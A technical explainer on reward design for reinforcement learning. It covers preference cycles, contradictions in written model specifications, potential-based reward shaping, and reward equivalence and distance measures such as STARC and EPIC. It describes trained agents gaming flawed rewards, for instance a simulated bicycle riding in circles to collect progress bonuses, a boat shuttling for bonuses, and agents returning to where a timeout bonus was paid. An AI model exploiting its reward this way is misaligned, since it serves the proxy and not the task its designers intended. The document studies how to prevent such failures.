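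No set of scores can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Liu and colleagues proved that, if there are no exact ties, a reward can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. They also proved that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough.

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that raters prefer response a to response b is

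exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))].

The fit produces scores whether or not there is a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often in the data, the best fit gives X, Y and Z the same score. The model then predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, although the true split is two to one, and the reward does not favour any of the three during training.

Uneven data give a more misleading result. Suppose the dataset compares X with Y four times as often as either of the other pairs. The best fit then puts X first, Z second and Y last, and predicts that 56% of raters prefer X to Z, when only 33% do. If the dataset had compared Y with Z most often, Y would have come first. The winner depends on which pair is compared most often, even though the raters' opinions are the same in both cases.

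How often this happens in practice is uncertain. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a 1 in 16 chance of a cycle with three options, under a standard assumption about how voters' rankings are distributed. Liu and colleagues proved that, with at least three raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Their model draws each rater's ranking at random and limits how much better one response can be than another. These assumptions may be reasonable for a set of equally good poems, but are much less so for a factual question on which raters agree that most possible answers are wrong.

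A cycle also matters less if it involves only inferior responses. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so it is still clear which response a majority would choose.

Data from real rankings suggest that cycles at the top are uncommon but not negligible. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers elections that include sports results and city rankings. In 86% of them, one option beat every other. In another 8%, an option was unbeaten but tied with another. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other option, which guarantees a cycle. For city rankings, that share was 35%.

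*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that cycles become much more likely when the options are almost tied. These cycles do little harm, because a ranking that overrides such a slim majority goes against only slightly more people than it agrees with.

AI judges can produce cycles without any disagreement between people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several orderings, each consistent on its own, so that its pooled choices form a cycle as the three groups' votes do.

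Scoring rules can create cycles too. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by which one did better on two out of three measures, such as accuracy, speed and output length, and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subject areas tested. The search covered many combinations of models and measures, which made a cycle easier to find. A weighted sum of the measures would never produce a cycle, but the designer would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for each second saved.

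None of these figures measures majority cycles among people who rate language-model responses. To measure such cycles, a developer needs at least three responses to the same prompt and several raters for each pair of responses. Data with only two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle, so the absence of cycles in that data is not evidence of consistency.

A developer who finds cycles in the preferences can train without assigning each response a score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the pairwise preferences as a game between two policies and trains towards its equilibrium. For the three groups, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. This avoids choosing a winner arbitrarily, but every user gets their least favourite response a third of the time.

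### Contradictions in written specifications

Some developers guide training with a long document that describes how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Two rules in such a document can conflict in a particular situation even though each is sensible alone. A grader that applies both will still produce a score, but that score depends on how the grader weighs the two rules, which the document's writers did not specify.

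Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts through models' behaviour. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write user requests that set the two values against each other. After removing near-duplicates, they had over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and an AI grader scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

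Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether five OpenAI models' answers to samples of these scenarios complied with the Model Spec. The table counts answers judged non-compliant or ambiguous as failures.

| Scenarios | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In a finer breakdown, all five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. Zhang and colleagues argue that when five different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. They read some of these cases and found conflicting rules, such as assuming that users have good intentions and withholding information that might be dangerous.

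However, the study used disagreement between models as the predictor. Zhang and colleagues found the contradictions afterwards, by reading examples, and did not count them, so the study does not establish that contradictions predict violations. Harder scenarios in the high-disagreement sample could also explain the figures, and more simply. Among scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed 4.6% of the time in the random sample and 6.2% in the high-disagreement sample, a small increase. The judges agreed with each other on only 68% to 77% of answers.

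Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, checked the specification's text for contradictions. They point out that models' behaviour can mislead, because models may disagree when their training differed, and they may all resolve a real contradiction in the same way. They split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with the situation in which it applies and the behaviour it requires. They then grouped related rules of equal authority and had Claude Opus 5 search each group. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response satisfies both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

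The search cost about $56 and produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one of the five, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed straight into another program. One rule requires the model to give the translation without comment, and another requires it to point out the false premise. Searching the same groups without those three demands produced 221 candidates, but only three were real. Putting the whole document into a single prompt produced 16 candidates, and none were real.

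Five confirmed conflicts are a minimum, and a search that finds none is weak evidence that none exist. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) asked two models to find conflicts between written coding rules. When the researchers planted opposing rules, one model found 9 of 11 and the other found 5 of 11. Both models failed in all five attempts to find a conflict that had come up in the researchers' own rule set, between two rules with no words in common.

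Xie and colleagues did not test whether the conflicts they found affect any trained model. But fixing a confirmed contradiction takes a sentence or two on which rule has priority, so it is worth doing before training even if the benefit is uncertain.

A reward function can match the stated preferences everywhere only if they contain no cycles or contradictions, but consistent preferences can still be wrong for the intended task. If a set of preferences meets all five conditions, so does its exact reverse, and multiplying every reward by −1 expresses that reverse. The linear program for the boat can also find a reward function for a designer who lists shuttling as the only acceptable policy. For example, a reward of 1 for going to B and 0 for everything else gives shuttling a return of 5.26 and finishing a return of 1.

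## Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward that expresses the task exactly can still be hard to learn from. The boat receives its true reward only at the finish, so until it first gets there by luck, it has no feedback on whether it is getting closer. Designers therefore often add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, describe how this can go wrong. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their report that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each circle it earned the bonus while riding towards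 the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

The boat's bonus of 1 for going from A to B has the same fault. The remedy is to add the bonus when the agent moves closer and subtract it when the agent moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such a bonus, properly discounted, does not change which policies are optimal.

### Why the bonuses cancel

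The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the ordinary reward plus the bonus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discounted bonuses along a run s₀, s₁, …, s_T add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so it cancels. The last term, γ^T·Φ(s_T), disappears if the run ends in a state with potential 0, or if the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the run starts but not on what the agent does.

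Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. This preserves the whole ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

For the boat, a natural choice is Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0.

| Move | True reward | Bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | γ | γ |
| B to A | 0 | −1 | −1 |
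| B to G | 10 | −1 | 9 |

With the new bonus, each lap from A to B and back earns γ − γ = 0. Finishing earns γ + 9γ = 10γ, the same as under the true reward. With the old bonus and γ = 0.99, shuttling forever earns 50.3 and finishing earns 10.9. The new bonus still gives early feedback, because the boat receives γ as soon as it reaches B.

The guarantee covers only the bonus. If the designer adds a bonus based on the same potentials to a reward that already favours shuttling, shuttling will still be the boat's best policy.

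### Are other bonuses always harmful?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus is not potential-based, then adding it changes the optimal policies for some transition probabilities and some original reward, though it may still leave them unchanged in the task at hand.

The boat's old bonus is an example. At γ = 0.9, finishing earns 1 + 0.9·10 = 10 and shuttling earns 5.26, so finishing is still the best policy. But if a current near the finish wrecks the boat on 60% of its attempts to enter, trying to finish is worth only 1 + 0.9·4 = 4.6, and shuttling becomes the best policy. Under the true reward, trying to finish would still be best, because shuttling earns nothing. The potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in both cases.

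The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any state might lead directly to any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved it under the much weaker assumption that, wherever a state can lead to two different states, different actions could lead to each. A designer who knows that the environment is a grid, but not where the walls are, is therefore still limited to potential-based bonuses if the bonus must leave the best policy unchanged wherever the walls are.

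Several changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged, including adding a potential-based bonus and multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

### Checking a bonus

A designer can check whether an existing bonus F is potential-based by writing one equation for each possible transition, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = F(s,a,s′), and trying to solve for the potentials Φ. The bonus is potential-based exactly when this linear system has a solution that meets the boundary conditions. The designer needs to know γ and which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

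For the boat's old bonus, with γ = 0.9, three of the equations are:

- Idle at A: 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A) = 0, so Φ(A) = 0.
- A to B: 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 1, so Φ(B) = 1.11.
- B to A: 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(B) = 0, so Φ(B) = 0.

The last two contradict each other, so the bonus is not potential-based. The equations also suggest a repair, which is to keep the bonus of 1 for reaching B and subtract 1.11 for leaving B in either direction.

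When there are too many states to solve the whole system, a local test from Jenner and colleagues compares a pair of two-step routes that share a start state and an end state. A potential-based bonus must have the same discounted total on both. Under the old bonus, idling twice at A gives a total of 0, while going to B and back gives 1. One such mismatch proves that the bonus has no potential. Finding no mismatch on any pair of routes is proof of a potential only if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that meet in a common state.

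Either test catches the simple coding error of leaving out γ and writing the bonus as Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With Φ(B) = 100, each lap then earns 100 − 0.9·100 = 10, and shuttling forever earns 52.6, which is more than the 100 + 0.9·(10 − 100) = 19 earned by finishing.

If a bonus passes this check, it provably leaves the best policy unchanged in any environment with those transitions. Failing the check is weaker evidence that the bonus changes the best policy. For example, the old bonus fails at γ = 0.9, but finishing is still the best policy.

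### Conditions that are easy to forget

The potential of every terminal state has to be 0, a condition that Grześ analysed in 2017. Suppose the boat's designer subtracts 20 from all three potentials, including the one for G. Idling at A then beats finishing, even though the differences between the states' potentials are unchanged. At γ = 0.9, idling earns 0.9·(−20) + 20 = 2 per step, or 20 in total. Finishing earns only 12.8, because the run ends and the bonuses stop. Resetting Φ(G) to 0 raises the return from finishing to 29 and restores its lead of 9 over idling.

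*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) applies the same rule to runs that the training code cuts off after a fixed number of steps. If the last state before the cut-off keeps its potential, the agent has a reason to end the run in some kinds of states rather than others.

Zero terminal potential can make a bonus useless for training a language model. Suppose a designer uses Φ to score how promising each partial answer is, with γ = 1. The bonuses over a complete answer add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the bonus has no effect if each answer gets a single total score. It can affect learning only if the training method assigns credit to individual steps.

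On runs that never end, the potentials must also be bounded. For example, suppose an agent can either increase a counter by 1 or leave it alone at each step, with Φ(n) = 1/γⁿ. Starting from 0, increasing the counter at every step earns a total bonus of 0, while never increasing it earns −1. When the agent keeps increasing the counter, the potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it, so the last term of the sum does not shrink to 0. Tasks with finitely many states avoid this problem because their potentials are always bounded.

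Designers sometimes want to update the potentials during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if the bonus uses the potential of s′ at the time of arrival and the potential of s at the time of departure. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes how software can break this pairing. Many training methods store and reuse old transitions. If the code recomputes the arrival half of a stored bonus with new potentials but not the departure half, the terms no longer cancel. A boat that receives 2γ for arriving at B and loses only 1 for leaving has a net gain of γ on every lap. Recomputing both halves with the same potentials avoids the problem, but the rewards the agent learns from then keep changing.

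In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to depend on the action as well as the state. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the agent's first action, so the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back to its estimates before it chooses. Suppose that on the two-button machine, left gives a reward of 2, right gives 1, and γ = 0.9. If the agent presses left from the second step on, pressing left first is worth 20 and pressing right first is worth 19. With Φ(left) = 5 and Φ(right) = 0, the shaped values are 15 and 19, so an agent that skips the correction wrongly presses right.

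### A guarantee that turned out to be false

Potentials are awkward to write because it is often easier to say which actions deserve a bonus than to rate every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method meant to turn any bonus into one that leaves the best policy unchanged. While the agent learns the task, the method learns an action-dependent potential Φ(s,a) equal to minus the total future bonus. Once it has learned this potential, γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals, on average, the bonus the designer wanted. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent would not need to correct its choices as long as the potentials started at 0.

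Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The correction at any moment should be the current potential. The potential at the start of training is 0, which is the right correction only for the first step, because the potentials change after that. Without the right correction, the agent trains on the task reward plus the raw bonus, which the method was supposed to prevent.

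The original experiments had used only helpful advice, so they could not reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a two-by-two grid with a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent did not converge to the shortest path, and more exploration did not help. With the right correction, it did converge. But when they reversed the advice to point towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The potentials kept falling as the agent learned them, so the correction discouraged the moves the advice was meant to encourage.

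Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and instead biases the agent's choices towards the advice, with the bias fading to zero before training ends. This worked with good and bad advice on the small grid, and it sped up learning with good advice on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. However, they tuned the speed of the fade to the quality of the advice, which a designer can't do without knowing whether the advice is good. On the small grid, the best setting removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50.

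### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same, but not that training will find them or how long it will take. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows how much this leaves open for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the return from taking one action in one state and acting well afterwards. When action a in state s gives reward r and leads to state s′, the method moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards r + γ·max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′.

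With shaping, the gap between the target and the current estimate is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

Now take a second learner that gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value. Its gap is

r + γ·max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)],

which is the same number. Given the same experience, the two learners therefore make identical updates forever. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as most common rules do. In this setting, a potential-based bonus is simply an initial guess about how good each state is. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks.

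Poorly chosen potentials can slow learning. Suppose the boat's designer sets Φ(A) = 100 and the other potentials to 0, with a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Each idle step lowers the equivalent estimate for idling by only 1%, so it takes about 240 idle steps to fall from 100 to 9, the true value of being at A. At γ = 0.99, the same fall takes over 2,000 steps. Wiewiora cites earlier results that, in goal-reaching tasks, starting values that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. Optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time if the environment is deterministic.

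Ng and colleagues suggested setting Φ close to V*, the return that the best policy earns from each state. For the boat at γ = 0.9, V* is 9 at A and 10 at B. If Φ equals V*, going to B and then entering G each have a shaped reward of 0, while idling has −0.9 and returning to A has −1.9. The agent then only has to find the moves with a shaped reward of 0.

Müller and Kudenko tested this ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid with a table of Q-values. Agents that started with every Q-value at 0 learned quickly but took a long time to settle, and a starting value of 0.01 fixed that. Agents that started at 1 or −1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. When the starting value is 1, the estimate for each action falls after the agent tries it, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times. When it is −1, even a poor action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating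 it.

Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the terminal ones leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can affect how quickly the agent learns that policy. In tests on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, with starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and different constants, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting value.

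With a reward of −1 per step instead, some runs succeeded quickly and others never did, even with the matching constant, which is −20 for a starting value of 0. The training code treated the time cut-off as a terminal state, so an agent received a bonus of about 20 whenever time ran out. Some agents learned to return to the place where that had last happened.

The choice of constant also mattered for neural networks. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, constants of one sign sped up learning, while those of the other sign kept performance near zero. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent solved the task reliably with only two of the constants tested. These are small, standard tasks with ten training runs per setting, but the results show that two bonuses covered by the same theorem can have opposite effects on training.

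Enforcing the guarantee can also remove the benefit of a bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. That bonus can change the optimal policy, and agents trained on it tend to seek out danger, a habit that researchers call "dancing with skulls". The paper tested three ways of keeping the bonus from changing the optimal policy, including Behboudian and colleagues' fading advice, and none of them beat the unmodified bonus.

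One of the three methods adds the bonus during the game and cancels it with a penalty on the last step. Because of discounting, a penalty that late must be very large to cancel an early bonus. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. This may partly explain why the method does badly in long games.

Forbes and colleagues' method changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best, and it improved on the unmodified bonus. It also allows bonuses that are not potential-based but still leave the best policy unchanged. The proof assumes that the agent knows the true optimal values, but in practice the agent uses estimates it learns during training. A designer therefore cannot check before training whether a bonus meets this condition without first solving the task.

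### Potentials written by vision-language models

Designers can now use an AI model to produce the potentials. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-based potential to guide teams of agents towards behaviour that people would consider common sense. With several agents, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. It does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

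Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested the theorem more directly in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They trained a simulated robot arm on seven tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. The task reward was 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position, and 0 otherwise. A small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chose the image closer to the goal from each pair it was shown. A second network learned from these choices to score images.

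They used those scores as potentials and compared the results with an existing method that adds the learned scores directly to the reward. They also measured how often the vision-language model chose correctly, using 100 images per task. Always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct choices | Scores as potentials | Scores as direct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
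| Microwave | 75.3% | faster than no bonus | faster than no bonus |
| Top burner | 70.2% | faster than no bonus | held back learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | faster than no bonus | held back learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | faster than no bonus | held back learning |
| Window | 54.7% | faster than no bonus | faster than no bonus |
| Door and drawer | 48.5% and 47.7% | slightly faster than no bonus | could fall below no bonus |

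A designer who knew the theorem would expect this pattern. Errors in the direct rewards could change the best policy, and some of those runs settled on poor policies, whereas errors in the potentials could only affect the speed of learning. On the button task, the potentials even beat a detailed reward written by hand, which was not potential-based and could lead to worse policies. The results are averages over five runs per setting. Training was slower and less reliable on the three kitchen tasks (the microwave, burner and light switch) than on the others.

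The accuracy of the choices poorly predicted which tasks were at risk. Direct rewards worked on the window task, where 54.7% of the choices were correct, but failed on the burner task, where 70.2% were. One reason may be that the errors were not random. On the four tasks outside the kitchen, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

Within a single task, more accurate labels did lead to faster learning. Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model on the door task with labels of known accuracy and ran each setting 20 times. The gains were clear at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than those with no bonus. Yet even when every label was wrong, the agents learned the task and eventually did better than those with no bonus. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bonus made the arm explore more, even in the wrong direction.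 If so, some of the gains in the table may come from extra movement rather than from what the vision-language model recognised in the images.

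## Which reward functions are equivalent, and how far apart are the others?

A potential-based bonus can change every number in a reward function without changing the best policy, so a designer learns very little from comparing two reward functions number by number. A designer learns more from knowing whether the two rank policies the same way and, if they don't, how much true return could be lost by training on the wrong one.

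### Changes that keep the policy ordering

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogued the changes to a reward that do not affect behaviour. These include potential shaping and multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The paper added redistribution over next states, which changes how the reward for an action depends on where the action leads but keeps the average the same.

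When the boat in the current tries to enter the finish, it succeeds 60% of the time, drifts back to A 30% of the time and hits the rocks 10% of the time. A reward of 10 for finishing averages 6 per attempt, and so does a reward of 60 for hitting the rocks and nothing for finishing. As long as the current stays the same, every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, so the two rewards give the same policy ordering. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value without changing that ordering.

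Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards have the same policy ordering in a given environment if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

If runs never end, adding a constant to every reward is a form of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. This no longer holds if runs can end, because the terminal potential has to be 0, and the constant can then make idling better than finishing.

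A larger set of changes keeps the same optimal policies but can reorder the others. Such a change gives each state s any number ψ(s) as its new value, then sets the rewards so that the average of R(s,a,s′) + γψ(s′) over next states s′ equals ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before and is less than ψ(s) for every other action. Skalse and Abate call this an optimality-preserving transformation and prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies if and only if such a transformation turns one into the other.

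| Change | What it depends on | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | γ | the whole policy ordering |
| Redistribution over next states | transition probabilities | the whole policy ordering |
| Positive scaling | nothing | the whole policy ordering |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | γ and transition probabilities | the optimal policies only |

At γ = 0.9, the boat's proxy, with its bonus of 1 for going from A to B, is an optimality-preserving transformation of the true reward. Finishing is the best policy under both, but the two rewards order some other policies differently. A lazy policy that finishes in one run out of ten and idles in the rest has a true return of 0.9 and a proxy return of 1, while shuttling has a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 5.26. Training on this proxy produces a boat that finishes if it reaches the optimum, but could produce one that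 shuttles if it stops early. This is a reason to want a proxy that orders all policies correctly.

### What data can pin down

The same equivalence classes limit what designers can learn about a reward from data. If two rewards would produce exactly the same data, a designer cannot tell them apart, however much data they collect. This is called partial identifiability, and how much it matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward.

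The table gives what remains undetermined with unlimited data, according to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues.

| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an agent that uses every optimal action and no others | any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Demonstrations by an agent that makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often | shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between whole runs | shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for transitions that no run can reach |
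| Error-free comparisons between whole runs | all of the above row, positive scaling, and sometimes more |

In the last two rows, noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than perfect ones, because the frequency of a rater's errors reveals how far apart two values are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who prefers X to Y 73% of the time values X higher by 1, and one who prefers it 95% of the time values it higher by 3. A rater who never errs reveals only the order. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, the values could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. A coin flip between X and Z is worse than Y in the first case and better in the second, so error-free comparisons may not determine the best policy when outcomes involve chance.

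If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, a chatbot's reward model can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted comparison. This ambiguity is mostly harmless. GRPO subtracts the average score of the responses sampled for each prompt, so the constants have no effect on training. They do distort comparisons of raw scores across prompts.

All of this assumes the designer has the right model of how people produce the data. Skalse and Abate found that a method designed for noisy demonstrators of the kind in the table can still recover the right policy ordering if it assumes the wrong amount of noise. No other departure from the assumed model is safe in general. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild errors in the model can produce very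 large errors in the inferred reward.

### When the environment changes

Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and not in another. If the boat is in calm water, where every attempt to enter the finish succeeds, the reward of 10 for finishing still encourages it to finish, but it can never receive the reward of 60 for hitting the rocks.

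Two rewards with the same expected value for every action in one environment can even favour opposite actions in another. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that steps right is equally likely to land directly right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for landing anywhere on the right and −1 for landing anywhere on the left. A second gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for landing on either right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours stepping right and the second favours stepping left.

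Changing the discount factor can do the same. Suppose a designer adds 900 to the reward for entering a state M and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.9 this is potential shaping, so the two changes cancel when the agent passes through M. At γ = 0.99 they add up to 900 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −90, which may be enough to make the agent avoid M.

These examples are contrived, but they follow from a general theorem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities of two environments differ, however slightly, redistribution in the first can give an action any expected reward in the second. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the next state, and it describes which rewards the data fail to rule out, not which one a learning method will typically choose. Data from several environments narrow the possibilities.

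### Building a distance

Most pairs of rewards are not equivalent, so a designer also needs a measure of how far apart they are. The size of the difference between the two rewards doesn't work, because by that measure a reward is far from 100 times itself, although both order policies the same way, and a very small reward is close to its negative, although they order policies in opposite ways.

The remedy is to convert each reward to a standard member of its class before comparing. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-step method.

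**Standardise.** Choose any policy π and keep it fixed. Let V(s) be the return that π earns from state s under the reward in question. Replace the reward for taking action a in state s with

c(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a)·[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Averaging over next states removes redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potentials cancel.

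**Normalising** divides the resulting list of numbers by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares), which removes differences in scale.

**Compare.** Take half the straight-line distance between the two normalised lists. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

For the original boat at γ = 0.9, a convenient π idles at A and returns to A from B. Under the true reward this policy earns nothing, so V is 0 everywhere and the standard form is the reward itself. Under the potential-based reward from the previous section, V(A) is 0 and V(B) is −1. Standardizing then removes the bonuses, giving 0.9 + 0.9·(−1) − 0 = 0 for going to B and 9 + 0 − (−1) = 10 for entering G.

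| Reward | Idle, go to B, return, enter G | Standard form | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 |
| True plus potential-based bonus | 0, 0.9, −1, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 |
| Proxy | 0, 1, 0, 10 | 0, 1, 0, 10 | 0.05 |
| Bonus for reaching B alone | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| True, reversed | 0, 0, 0, −10 | 0, 0, 0, −10 | 1 |

The proxy's distance is also 0.05 at γ = 0.99, where the best policy under the proxy shuttles forever and never finishes, so a small distance does not rule out a bad optimal policy. The distance is small because the chosen π collects the bonus at most once after any single action, so the standard form compares a single bonus of 1 with a finish worth 10. Other choices of π give very different distances.

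| Fixed policy π | Distance at γ = 0.9 | Distance at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle at A, return from B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Go to B, enter G | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Choose at random | 0.10 | 0.97 |

All three are valid distances under the theory. The random policy, which Skalse and colleagues used in their experiments, gives a much better warning in this case.

### What the distances prove about regret

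Skalse and colleagues use the name STARC for any distance built this way, with some freedom in how to standardise, normalise and compare. They proved an upper bound on regret. Suppose the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then the true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U·(max J − min J)·d,

where J is the true return, d is the distance between the rewards, and max J and min J are the best and worst true returns that any policy can get. The bound covers any such move, not just a move to the optimum, so it still applies when training stops early.

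They also proved a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant L. For any two rewards, there is a pair of policies for which the loss is at least L·(max J − min J)·d. Worst-case regret is therefore small exactly when the distance is small, and any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. If each policy is a point and each reward a direction, STARC measures roughly the angle between two rewards after discarding the components that cannot affect the ordering of policies.

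The constants don't depend on the two rewards, but they do depend on the environment and on the version of STARC. For the boat at γ = 0.99, switching from finishing to shuttling raises the proxy return and loses the entire range of true return. With the first choice of π, d is 0.05, so U has to be at least 20. Without knowing U, a designer learns almost nothing about regret from a distance of 0.05. Even at γ = 0.9, a policy that finishes in about 53% of runs and idles in the rest has the same proxy return as shuttling, so the worst-case loss is 53% of the range.

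Two earlier distances make different trade-offs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which does not use the dynamics at all. It removes shaping by comparing each transition's reward with averages over randomly chosen states and actions:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

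where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2).

Gleave and colleagues proved that training to the optimum on reward B instead of reward A loses at most

16·K·‖R_A‖·D / (1 − γ),

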